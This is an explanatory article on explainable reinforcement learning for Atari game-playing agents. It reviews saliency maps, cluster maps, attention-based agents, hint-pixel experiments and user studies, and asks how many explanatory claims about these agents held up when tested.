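# How often explanations of game-playing AI agents failed when tested

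## Game-playing agents, explanations of them, and what counts as a failed one

A game-playing agent is a neural network that has learned by trial and error to choose actions in a game. Training adjusts the network's weights, a large set of numbers, until its scores go up. The trained agent may play very well, but its makers cannot tell why by reading the weights. Since 2013, researchers have tried to explain how such agents play, using heat maps of the screen, descriptions of what an agent "aims for" and, more recently, accounts of the computations inside the network. This field is called explainable reinforcement learning, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers in it. Far fewer studies have gone back to check whether such explanations are true.

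### From pixels to actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to make a deep network learn to play this way from the screen image. Their network, built at the company DeepMind, takes in the last four frames of the game, in grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. It needs more than one frame because a single still would not show which way a ball is moving. It outputs a number for each of the 4 to 18 joystick actions the game allows, and the agent takes the action with the highest number. With the same design on seven games, it beat all earlier methods on six and a human expert on three. But each game needs its own training run. The book *Learning to Play* (2026)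 notes that a network trained for one game could not play another well.

Pong, a table-tennis game with two paddles, can illustrate the basic terms. Suppose the ball is flying towards the top of the agent's side, and the agent can move its paddle up, keep it still or move it down. The agent gets a reward of +1 when the opponent misses the ball and −1 when the agent misses it. The *return* is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number slightly below 1.

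The agent's *policy* is its rule for turning a game state into a probability for each action. In an example with invented numbers, the policy gives 67% to up, 24% to still and 9% to down. The *action value*, or Q-value, of an action is the expected return if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. In the example, the Q-values are 0.8 for up, 0.2 for still and −0.6 for down. The *state value* is the expected return from the current position if the policy chooses the action. It equals the average of the three Q-values weighted by the policy's probabilities, or about 0.53. *Logits* are the raw scores from which a network computes its probabilities. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0, the network raises the constant e to each of them, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, then divides each result by their total to get 67%, 24% and 9%.

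The 2013 network, known as a deep Q-network or DQN, outputs Q-values and has no separate policy. An *actor-critic* agent has two kinds of output. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced a version called A3C, in which the actor outputs the policy, the critic outputs the state value, and the two share every layer of the network except the last. The critic's estimate is used in training to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. During play, only the actor chooses moves.

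An explanation always explains a particular output. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that a Q-value combines how good the position is with how good the action is in that position. If covering the scoreboard lowers all three Pong Q-values by 0.3, the agent moves as before, but a heat map of any one of those Q-values would mark the scoreboard as important.

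### Why Atari

The Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets a program play the games of the Atari 2600 home console, made this research practical. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, wanted games that were varied, interesting to people, and free of experimenter's bias because outsiders had written them. The games also take little computing power to run. A screen is 160 by 210 pixels, the joystick allows 18 actions, and the software plays at up to 6,000 frames per second, a hundred times normal speed. According to Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019), in *Toybox*, Atari became the default benchmark after DeepMind published a second DQN paper in *Nature* in 2015. It is still in use, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports tests of agents on altered versions of 17 Atari games.

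Atari games are attractive for research on explaining agents because every reader can tell the ball from the paddle, but they have two drawbacks. First, the console had no source of randomness, so each game starts in the same state and the same actions always lead to the same result. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) warn in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that an agent can therefore score highly by memorising a good sequence of actions, without reacting to the screen at all. Such an agent might look skilled to a spectator. Second, the standard software could save and restore a game but gave researchers very little means of changing its state, for instance by removing a single brick from a wall. Tosch and colleagues wrote their own versions of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders so that they could make such changes.

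### The three parts of a claim

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall, so that the ball gets behind it and knocks out many bricks as it bounces around. DQN agents ended up playing in a way that looked like this. *From Pixels to Actions*, a Google Research post for the general public, listed this among the agent's "surprisingly far-sighted strategies" and said that the agent had learned to dig the tunnel first.

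An explanatory claim is a statement that an agent has learned some representation or strategy, offered as the reason for its behaviour. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, propose a standard form for such claims when they are based on a heat map: *something on the screen* is salient, so the agent has learned *some representation*, which results in *some behaviour*. In the tunnel example, the bricks are salient, so the agent has supposedly learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, which results in it manoeuvring the paddle to send the ball there.

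A heat map of this kind, or saliency map, scores each part of the screen by how much it affects the network's output; a common way to make one is to blur a small patch and measure the change. Suppose the map lights up around the tunnel. That is direct evidence of salience: the pixels there affect the output. (Even this needs a little care, because a blurred patch makes a picture that the game itself never produces, and nobody trained the network on such pictures.)

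The bright patch is much weaker evidence about what the agent has learned. A network that had only learned to associate dark pixels in the upper left corner with points would produce a bright patch in the same place, without any concept of a tunnel that it could apply elsewhere. Moving the tunnel helps distinguish the two possibilities. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the brick pattern in one frame, the bright patch did not keep its pattern and intensity around the tunnel's new position.

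A map of one frame cannot show behaviour such as aiming, which an agent does over many frames. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) drew separate maps for the actor and the critic, and reported that their Breakout agent enters a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. The critic's map lit up at the left end of the wall, but the critic does not choose the moves. An agent that expected more points from that corner, but made no particular effort to steer the ball there, could have produced the same map.

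Researchers usually watch the agent play as well as looking at the map, and the recordings do show the tunnels. They therefore have some evidence of salience and some evidence of behaviour. The claim is an explanation because it includes a learned representation that connects the two, but that representation is still a guess.

### Five verdicts

In a hypothetical game, an agent steers a boat into harbour, and a paper claims that the agent steers by the lighthouse. Five things can happen to this claim.

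| Verdict | When it applies | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Held | The agent did what the claim predicts | Testers move the lighthouse, and the boat changes course to match every time |
| Narrowed | The claim is true only under conditions that its authors did not state | The boat follows the lighthouse only in the left half of the screen |
| Failed | The agent did not do what the claim predicts | The boat keeps to its old course wherever the lighthouse stands |
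| Not testable | No possible result would count against the claim as worded | "The agent finds the lighthouse reassuring" |
| Untested | A test is possible and nobody has run it | Nobody ever moves the lighthouse |

"Failed" is a verdict on the explanation. The boat may still reach harbour every time.

The hardest category to define is "not testable". It rests on the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some conceivable observation would show it to be false. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that researchers explaining neural networks too often show a striking picture without saying which outcome would have proved them wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) asks for much the same of newer work, including "clear criteria for success or failure".

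Atrey and colleagues give an example from Seaquest, a submarine game in which the player rescues divers. An earlier paper had explained that a diver was "misunderstood as an enemy" and shot at. It is hard to say how one would show that an agent had not misunderstood a diver. "The agent fires at divers as often as at enemies" would be much easier to test, because anyone can count the shots. A verdict on an explanation therefore applies only to its exact wording, and a similar sentence may deserve a different verdict.

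A claim belongs under "untested" if it can't be tested only because the right equipment is missing. Tosch and colleagues were right that the tunnel claims could not be tested in the standard Atari software, but the claims were always clear enough that a suitable test could show them to be false.

If a method of drawing heat maps turns out to be unreliable, the claim that its maps reflect what the network learned has failed. Claims that people based on those maps, such as a claim about tunnels, lose support and are untested again, but they have not been shown false.

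### The same network, or one like it

Testers rarely have the original agent, so they usually train a new one and test that. Greydanus and colleagues studied agents trained with A3C that had a memory layer, which carries information from frame to frame. Atrey and colleagues trained their own agents with a related method, A2C, and without a memory layer. They say their choice of model was arbitrary, because they were interested in the method of testing.

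A bad result on the new network counts less against a claim about the old one than a bad result on the old one would, because training depends partly on chance. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained ten agents for each combination of game and learning method, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. Each agent then played 100 games. The ten agents had much the same spread of scores in some combinations but different spreads in others, and for Space Invaders the pooled scores fell into two separate clumps. In Breakout, one of Tosch and colleagues' seeds produced an agent that averaged below two points in every trial. Scores are only a rough sign of strategy, but agents with such different scores are not playing the same way. If changing the seed alone can change how an agent plays, changing the architecture and learning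 method presumably can too.

A retrained agent may show no sign of aiming at tunnels even if the original agent did aim at them. If ten out of ten retrained agents fail the test, though, it becomes hard to believe that the original was an exception. A single failure is stronger evidence against a general claim such as "Breakout agents learn to tunnel", because that claim covers the retrained agent too, and one clear exception is enough to narrow it. Similarly, when a claim about the original agent holds on a similar network, it gains some support but still lacks a direct test.

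### Kinds of test, and the share that fail

Most of the tests are of four kinds. In a randomised-weights test, or sanity check, testers replace the network's learned weights with random ones and see whether the explanation changes, as it should. In input degradation, they cover the screen bit by bit, starting with the pixels ranked highest in the map, and see whether the output collapses quickly. In a game-state intervention, they change the game, by moving a brick or an enemy, and see whether the agent responds as it should if the claim is true. In activation patching, they copy some internal activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and see whether the output shifts towards that of the first run.

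The sanity check and input degradation test the map, and therefore claims about salience. Changing the game tests behaviour directly and what the agent has learned indirectly. Activation patching is the most direct test of what the agent has learned, but a null result is hard to interpret. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was elsewhere in the network. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows why that can be wrong. If two components must both carry the new information before the output changes, patching either one alone has no effect, although both matter.

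The failure rate, or the share of claims that failed, depends on which claims are counted. Suppose researchers have published 50 testable claims, others have tested five of them, and four of the five failed. The failure rate is 80% of the tested claims and 8% of the published ones. The share of the 50 that is actually false could be anything from 8%, if every untested claim is true, to 98%, if every one is false. The five tested claims are not a reliable guide to the rest, since people tend to test claims that are famous or already look doubtful. The rate also depends on whether a narrowed claim counts as a failure. A rate therefore means little without its denominator, and the possible denominators differ widely in this field. Of the 46 claims about agents that Atrey and colleagues collected from papers using saliency maps, only three came with any further experimental evidence.

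## The first explanations of Atari agents, 2013 to 2018

Eleven of those 46 claims come from three papers written between 2015 and 2018, and Atrey and colleagues found no follow-up experiment for any of the eleven. In each paper, the researchers made pictures of what a network was doing, and the claims are their descriptions of what they saw in those pictures.

### Value curves and cluster maps

In the first paper on deep Atari agents, Mnih and colleagues (2013) offered a small explanation by plotting the value that their network predicted over 30 frames of Seaquest. The value jumped when an enemy appeared on the left of the screen, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit it, and fell back to roughly where it had started once the enemy was gone. They concluded that their method can learn how the value changes over "a reasonably complex sequence of events". The graph supports this modest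 claim for those 30 frames, but it can't show which pixels caused the jump. A network that raised its estimate whenever anything came in from the left would have produced the same initial jump.

DeepMind's 2015 paper in *Nature* made the Breakout tunnel famous. Google Research overstated DQN's performance when it wrote, in its post about the paper, that strategies like tunnelling let DQN reach the maximum attainable score. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, give the maximum as 896 points, for clearing two walls worth 448 points each, and put the best networks of the time at around 450. They also note that discounting favours the tunnel. Later points count for less in the return, and a ball bouncing above the wall scores quickly. Digging a tunnel may therefore take less foresight than it seems.

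The *Nature* paper also used a picture of the network's internal activations, made with an algorithm called t-SNE, and Zahavy and colleagues turned this kind of picture into a method. They recorded 120,000 game states while a trained DQN played, and for each state they saved the 512 activations of the network's last hidden layer. t-SNE reduces these 512 dimensions to two or three and places each state as a dot on a map, where states with similar activations tend to land close together. The researchers coloured the dots by facts about the game, such as the position of the ball or the number of missing bricks, and could click on a dot to see its frame with a heat map. They then looked for clusters, followed the agent's path from one cluster to the next, and described in words what it was doing.

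In Breakout, Zahavy and colleagues found a group of three clusters in which the agent was digging at the left side of the wall. A game that entered this group stayed there until the tunnel was open, then moved to clusters in which the ball mostly bounced above the bricks. They concluded that the agent had learned a two-level policy of digging a tunnel on the left and then keeping the ball above the wall for as long as possible. They called the digging stage an *option*, the reinforcement learning term for a skill with its own conditions for starting and stopping.

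This is better evidence than a video of one good game, since it covers many states and uses the network's activations. But part of the pattern comes from the game. Bricks do not reappear until the whole wall is gone, so until then play can move from frames without a tunnel to frames with one, but not back. Frames with similar walls also look alike, so the activations of a network that does not represent tunnels could form much the same clusters.

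A bug in the game software sometimes lets the ball pass through an unfinished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues found that the network put these moments in their own cluster and valued them as highly as the moments after a finished tunnel. They took this as a sign that the network represents how the game works and not only what the pixels look like. However, a ball above the wall is also visible in the pixels, so the network's response to the bug does not establish this.

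Their account of Seaquest mixes observations that can be checked by counting with others that can't. The agent never explored the bottom of the screen and never collected more than two divers. Its value estimates followed the oxygen level and the number of enemies, and they did not rise when a diver was within reach or on board. The reward explains much of this, because the game awards points for divers only after the player has brought six to the surface. The remark that a diver was "misunderstood as an enemy" has much less evidence behind it. It describes one of three heat maps printed side by side. Another marks both the diver and an enemy, and the third does not mark the diver.

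Zahavy and colleagues also claimed that dependence on the score display might explain why Breakout agents got stuck at about 450 points. The second wall looks just like the first, but the score at the top of the screen is higher, so a network that had come to depend on the score pixels might treat the second wall as unfamiliar. Heat maps from several games did highlight the score. The researchers suggested the right experiment, training an agent that cannot see those pixels, but left it to others.

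They did test one part of their work quantitatively. They had a program find the clusters and build a simplified model of the agent, which records the probability of moving from each cluster to each other cluster. None of 10,000 models built from random clusters scored better on their measures of fit. They then used the model to flag games whose moves between clusters started to resemble those of low-scoring games. Among 60 test games, the unflagged ones had a higher average score than the whole set, by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman. So the clusters do contain information about how well a game is going. But these results don't show whether "digging a tunnel" is the right name for what the network is doing in one of them, because the flagging would work equally well if the name were wrong.

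### Maps from derivatives

Cluster maps show which states a network treats alike, but not which part of the screen matters in a given state. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) introduced a new version of DQN and used heat maps to see which parts of the screen mattered to each of its two halves.

One half of their network estimates the state value V, and the other estimates the *advantage* of each action, which is the amount by which its Q-value exceeds the state value:

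A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In the Pong example from the previous section, the state value was 0.53 and the Q-values were 0.8 for moving up and −0.6 for moving down, so moving up had an advantage of 0.27 and moving down had an advantage of −1.13. The network calculates each action's Q-value by subtracting the average advantage from its estimate of that action's advantage, then adding its estimate of the state value.

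To draw a map, Wang and colleagues took the derivative of an output with respect to every pixel, a method that other researchers had developed for image classifiers. The full set of these derivatives is the *Jacobian*, hence the name Jacobian saliency. The two maps are

|∇ₛ V(s)| and |∇ₛ A(s, a\*)|

where a\* is the action with the highest advantage. A derivative measures how fast the output changes as one pixel gets slightly brighter. If it is 0.3 for some pixel, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.003. The vertical bars remove the sign, so a pixel that would lower the output by the same amount looks just as bright on the map.

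Two maps were useful because a map of the Q-value alone would have shown little about the choice of action. In Seaquest, Wang and colleagues found that the average state value in an ordinary trained network was about 15, while the best action's Q-value was only about 0.04 higher than the second best. The value of the position therefore made up nearly all of each Q-value.

"Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning" included maps for two moments in Enduro, a car-racing game, and videos were also posted. The value map lit up on the score and on the road, especially near the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map was nearly dark when the road ahead was empty and lit up when a car was directly in front. The paper concluded that the advantage half reacts to the screen "only when there are cars immediately in front", "so as to avoid collisions".

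The explanation is plausible and fits the design, since steering hardly matters on an empty road. But "only when" makes it a claim about every moment of every race, and "so as to avoid collisions" describes a purpose, which a derivative can't measure. Someone could check the first part by placing cars at different distances and recording how the advantage map changes. Checking the second would require evidence that the agent steers around cars in positions where it has not met them before.

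### Painting out whole objects

A Jacobian map is usually a scatter of bright dots, and a reader has to guess which object they belong to. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, scored objects instead. Their program finds each object by sliding a small template image over the screen until it matches. It then paints the object over with the background colour and runs the network again. The score of an object is

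w = Q(s, a) − Q(s₀, a)

where s is the original screen and s₀ is the screen without the object. Suppose that Ms. Pac-Man is about to turn right, that the Q-value of this is 5.0, and that it rises to 5.8 when the program paints out a ghost. Then w = −0.8, and the ghost counts as a "bad" object. A pellet whose removal lowers the Q-value gets a positive score and counts as "good".

Keeping the sign is an improvement because readers can now tell a threat from a prize. But the method needs a template for every kind of object, so somebody has to decide in advance what the objects are. If the agent depends on something without a template, such as the shape of an empty corridor, the map can't show it.

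### Blurring the screen, patch by patch

Greydanus and colleagues were also unhappy with Jacobian maps. They pointed out that the pixel change that moves the output fastest may have no physical meaning, and may produce a picture far from anything the game would show. Covering part of the screen with a grey square has a similar fault, because the square adds edges and a colour. They wanted to remove information without adding any, so they used a blur. If the blur falls on the ball in Pong, the ball is still there, but the network can no longer locate it exactly.

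The program starts with the current frame I and a blurred copy of it, A. It also makes a mask M, which has a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The numbers are highest at a chosen point (i, j) and fade away around it, over a distance of roughly five to ten pixels. The altered frame is a blend:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. If a pixel has a brightness of 1.0 in the frame and 0.2 in the blurred copy, and the mask at that pixel is 0.5, the new brightness is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Far from the chosen point, the mask is almost 0, so the pixels barely change.

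The program then runs the network on both frames and compares the results:

S = ½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here π stands for the actor's logits, the raw scores behind the action probabilities, and the squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences. Suppose the agent has three actions with logits (2.0, 0.5, −1.0), and blurring a patch changes them to (1.5, 0.5, −0.5). The differences are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Their squares add up to 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.5, and half of that is S = 0.25.

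That is the brightness of one spot on the map. The program repeats the procedure for every fifth pixel across and down, which gives 256 spots for a frame of 80 by 80 pixels, and stretches the result to the size of the screen. A separate map for the critic uses the squared change in the state value, S = ½(V(I) − V(I′))². The pictures show the actor's map in blue and the critic's in red.

S does not show whether the blur made the agent more or less sure of its choice. In the worked example, the blur lowered the probability of the first action from about 79% to 67%. If the blur had instead changed the logits to (2.5, 0.5, −1.5), that probability would have risen to 87%, and S would still be 0.25.

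The score is also harder to interpret because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a blur raised all three logits by 0.5, S would be 0.375, higher than in the worked example, yet the agent would play exactly as before. A bright spot in the actor's map may therefore have no influence on the agent's moves. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they produced sharper maps than probabilities did. Researchers later found another weakness in the method by randomising the network's weights, as the section "Whether the maps depend on what the agent learned, 2018 to 2026" describes.

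### What the blurred maps seemed to show

Greydanus and colleagues made videos of the maps for three episodes of 2,000 frames each, watched them, and wrote down what stood out. Their agents for Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout all scored well above human players.

The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. After watching it play, the researchers first thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But as the ball came towards the agent, the actor's map highlighted the agent's paddle and very little else, not even the ball. After the kill shot, it highlighted the ball. The researchers concluded instead that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability with a precise series of moves, and had overfit to this particular opponent.

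The conclusion may be right, but the maps support it less than they seem to. According to the paper, the ball is dark before the shot because its movement is predictable and so needs little attention. After the shot its movement is just as predictable, but the ball is bright, which the paper explains by saying that the paddles no longer matter. With these two reasons available, either pattern could have been explained. The program also blurs only the latest frame, and the agent has a memory layer. It could therefore remember the ball's path from earlier frames and rely on the ball heavily, even though the map is dark there. When Greydanus and colleagues compared Pong agents at different stages of training, they saw the maps shift slightly *towards* the ball.

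The natural way to test whether an agent has overfit to its opponent is to change the opponent. Researchers have since run experiments of this kind with altered versions of Pong, described in "Tests that change the game, 2019 to 2026".

In Space Invaders, the researchers concluded from the maps that the agent aimed at individual aliens rather than spraying shots at dense groups of them. The actor's map highlighted one alien, the agent shot at it, and the critic's map then highlighted the same alien, which they thought showed anticipation of the coming reward. Half-trained agents showed no such sequence and seemed to be "spraying bullets". This claim is more specific than the one about Pong, and it would be easy to test by deleting the highlighted alien just before the shot and seeing whether the ship holds its fire or moves to another target.

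In Breakout, Greydanus and colleagues expected the saliency maps to be bright at likely tunnel locations from early in the game. Instead, they found the sudden "tunneling mode" described in the previous section. In their example, the critic's map is fairly dim, then 20 frames later it is bright at the far left of the wall and stays so for another 70 frames. The surprise is to their credit because it shows that the maps could contradict the researchers' expectations. However, the change was in the critic, which does not choose the moves. The section "The 2020 audit of saliency claims" describes what happened when Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel.

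The most useful maps may have been those of agents that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps of several partly trained agents highlighted the corridors but not the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the game's rewards, where they noticed that the agent received zero reward, rather than a penalty, for being caught. Anyone can verify this. In Enduro, the map highlighted the distant mountains instead of a nearby car, "presumably as a navigation anchor", but nobody tested this explanation by moving the mountains.

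They were more cautious about memory. To see when the agent relied on it, they shrank the contents of the memory layer by 1% and measured the change in the policy. In Pong and Breakout, the change was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. They warned that the policy might be most sensitive to *any* disturbance at that moment, in which case the result would not be specific to memory. The same warning applies to a map of the screen, where a patch can become brighter because the policy is more sensitive overall, not because the agent has begun to use that patch.

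### The hint-pixel experiment

Greydanus and colleagues ran one proper test of their maps, by building agents for which they already knew what a correct map should show.

Greydanus and colleagues used a strong agent as the "expert". They added a few pixels to the top of every frame to show which action the expert was most likely to choose, then trained new agents to copy the expert. One group got correct hints, so an agent could copy the expert perfectly by reading the hints and ignoring the game. The researchers called these the overfit agents. The control agents got random hints, so they had to learn from the game itself. After three million frames of training, all the agents scored at or above the human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play.

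In all three games, the maps distinguished the overfit agents from the control agents. They highlighted the hint pixels for the overfit agents and the game itself for the control agents, which had pixels in the same place. The control group rules out the possibility that the method just marks anything small and bright at the top of the screen.

So the claim that these maps can reveal a planted cue held, but the result may not carry over to other kinds of cue. The hint was the kind of cue the method tests for: it sat in a fixed place, was small enough for a single blur to wipe out, and was sufficient by itself to determine the action. If the same hint had appeared in two corners of the screen, blurring one would have left the other intact. An agent that could read either would have carried on as before, and the maps might have highlighted neither corner even though the agent depended on nothing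 else. The maps could also miss a cue spread over the whole screen, such as the colour of the sky in Enduro, because each blur removes only a little of it.

The hint experiment did not test claims about strategy. A claim such as "the agent aims at this alien" describes a relation between the ship, the alien and the path of a shot over many frames, and the experiment contained no such relation. The researchers also had the advantage of knowing where to look. With an ordinary agent, someone has to decide what several bright patches on a map mean, and the experiment did not test that step.

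### Whether the maps helped people

Researchers also tested that step by showing people maps and asking them questions about the agent. Such a study measures whether people understand or predict an agent better with a map than without one. It does not directly measure whether the map is accurate, because a convincing but wrong map can also change people's answers. Such a study is most informative when the experimenters know the right answer beforehand.

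Greydanus and colleagues knew which agent was overfit because they used their own hint-pixel agents. They showed 31 students at Oregon State University videos of an overfit agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy. The share who correctly chose the control agent rose from 35.5% without maps to 58.1% with them. The share who wrongly chose the overfit agent fell from 48.4% to 25.8%, and 16.1% could not tell in either case.

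The number of students who answered correctly rose from 11 to 18. They all answered first without the maps and then with them, so some of the gain could have come from seeing the videos a second time. The answers to another question suggest that the maps caused most of it. When asked what the overfit agent mainly used to make its decisions, 67.7% said the ball before they saw the maps, and 67.7% said the hint pixels afterwards. The students had learned to spot a planted flaw in one pair of agents, and even when the maps highlighted that flaw, 13 of the 31 did not pick the better agent.

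Iyer and colleagues set a harder task for 40 people recruited at the University of Pittsburgh, who watched short clips of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man. In the first part, participants saw three frames of an object saliency map and had to say whether they belonged to the clip. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second. People could connect the maps with the game, but not very reliably.

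In the second part, the clip stopped just before an important turn, and people had to predict which way Ms. Pac-Man would go. Half saw the last three frames as ordinary screenshots, and half saw them as saliency maps. The map group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, a difference that was not significant.

The results varied by scene. One of the ten scenes had a cherry to the left and a line of pellets below. In that scene, 75% of the people with screenshots predicted that Ms. Pac-Man would turn towards the cherry, as a human player might, while 60% of those with maps correctly predicted that she would keep going down. The map group also did better in one other scene, and the screenshot group did better in a third. The maps seem to help when the agent does something a person wouldn't, but ten scenes are too few to say when that will be. The map group was also at a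 slight disadvantage, because they couldn't see the walls or tell what the objects were in those last three frames.

Two of the researchers behind the blurred maps also worked on a larger study, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019). It tested how well 124 non-experts understood an agent that played a simple strategy game. The study compared saliency maps with *reward decomposition*, which uses bars to show how much of each type of reward the agent expects from an action. In a game with a city to defend, for instance, one bar might stand for damage to enemies and another for damage to the city. One group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both, and a control group saw neither. The researchers then scored how well each person's account of the agent matched the way it worked.

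Only the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than the control group. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 31 people, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit and does not show that saliency maps alone are useless. It does suggest that the clear gain among the 31 students discussed earlier came partly from the question they had to answer, since it is much easier to see that an agent is focusing on a row of odd pixels than to work out why it chooses one sensible action over another.

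In 2021 Huber, who also led the saliency map benchmark mentioned in the previous section, published a user study with other colleagues that combined the maps with *strategy summaries*. These are recordings of the agent in a few carefully selected situations, meant to give people an idea of its overall behaviour, while a map explains a single decision. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) cites the result as evidence that saliency maps are "lacking" as explanations of single decisions. It keeps the summaries and replaces the maps with reward bars.

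## Agents with built-in attention, 2015 to 2021

The blur and object maps described so far come from a second calculation, which researchers run on a finished agent. From 2015, some researchers built the map into the agent instead. They added an attention layer, which gives each part of the screen a weight that controls how much of that part reaches the rest of the network. An attention map is a picture of these weights. It appeals to researchers because the agent used the weights in choosing its move, so they don't need to blur anything. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) lists nine earlier papers on built-in maps, starting with a 2015 variant of DQN.

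### How soft attention works

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built one of the most ambitious of these agents at DeepMind and trained it on 57 Atari games. Its vision network turns the screen into a grid of 27 by 20 positions. Each position i has a *key* kᵢ, a list of numbers used for matching, and a *value* vᵢ, a longer list with the content to pass on. A memory layer produces a *query* q, a list as long as a key. The attention layer then does three things:

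1. It scores each position by multiplying the query and the key number by number and adding up: sᵢ = q · kᵢ.
2. It turns the scores into weights that sum to one, just as a network turns logits into probabilities: aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).
3. It adds up the values in proportion to the weights: answer = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ.

Suppose there are three positions, the query is (1, 2), and the keys are (0, 1) on the left, (1, 0) in the middle and (2, −1) on the right. The scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values are the single numbers 6, 2 and 10, the answer is 0.67 × 6 + 0.24 × 2 + 0.09 × 10 = 5.4. The map would be bright on the left and almost black on the right. The attention is "soft" because every position contributes at least a little.

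Mott and colleagues' agent uses four queries at a time, so it has four maps. Adding up the values would discard their locations, so each key and value also includes a code for its position on the screen. A query can therefore match content, position, or both. The answers go to the memory layer, which produces the policy and the state value. A position with a weight of zero adds nothing to the answer, and this bottleneck is the main reason for treating the map as an explanation.

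Nikulin and colleagues designed their agent to multiply the activations at each position by a weight. They did not require the weights to sum to one, because doing so lowered the scores.

### Trip-wires, paths, tunnels and oxygen

In Space Invaders, Mott and colleagues saw two spots of attention following the ship, one on each side. When a bullet crossed one of the spots, the ship moved the other way. The researchers called the spots "trip-wires" and described a similar one in Breakout, at the point on the ball's path where the paddle has to start moving.

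The evidence for the trip-wires is a set of stills and videos, which show the spots and the dodging but not that the spots trigger the dodging. The agent has other attention maps and a memory, so it could have detected the bullet earlier and already started to dodge. A tester could set the attention weights at the spot to zero and see whether the ship still dodges.

In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, the agent's attention ran along the corridors leading away from the player. Mott and colleagues concluded that the agent scans possible future paths and chooses safe or rewarding ones. Their own comparison with the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues makes this less certain. In the frame they show, blurring affected the policy mostly near Ms. Pac-Man. The attention map that ran further ahead matched the places where blurring changed the state value, which the agent does not use to choose its moves.

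They also ran two real tests. In the first, they pasted a picture of a fish into Seaquest, coming from the left at the start of an episode, which never happens in training. The agent put attention on the fish, moved towards it and fired. The shot could not destroy the fish because it did not exist in the game, and the agent turned back and fired again. An agent replaying a memorised sequence would not have done this. But they describe only one episode and do not report how often the agent reacts this way.

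The second test checked whether the dark parts of the maps matter. Mott and colleagues set every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero, rescaled the rest, and let the agent play 15 times. The agent kept 88% of its usual score in Breakout, 89% in Ms. Pac-Man, 98% in Space Invaders and 116% in Seaquest, with margins of error between 11 and 29 percentage points. So the agent gets most of its information from the bright areas. The test can't show how the agent uses that information, because a bright spot beside the ship would pass the test whether or not it worked as a trip-wire.

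Nikulin and colleagues made two versions of their agent, one with sharp maps and one that played better but had coarse maps. In Breakout, the sharp maps lit up at the end of the tunnel as soon as it was complete, which the researchers took to suggest that the agent saw shooting through it as a good strategy. The coarse maps stayed bright over the gap in the bricks even after the ball had moved away. The researchers speculated that this agent had no concept of a tunnel and "simply strikes wherever it has managed to strike already". Both explanations would fit either set of maps.

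The claim about Seaquest is more convincing. As the oxygen ran low, the network's attention concentrated around the oxygen bar and the submarine surfaced to refill. The network has no memory layer, so it can't count the time since the last refill, and the bar is the obvious cue on the screen. Still, the evidence is a few selected frames and a video.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

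The main debate about whether attention weights explain anything took place among researchers who work on text. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied networks that classify texts or answer questions about them. Most of these networks had a recurrent encoder, which processes the whole text in both directions before the attention layer, so the activations at one word also contain information about the others. A high weight on "was" may be passing on information from "waste" a few words later.

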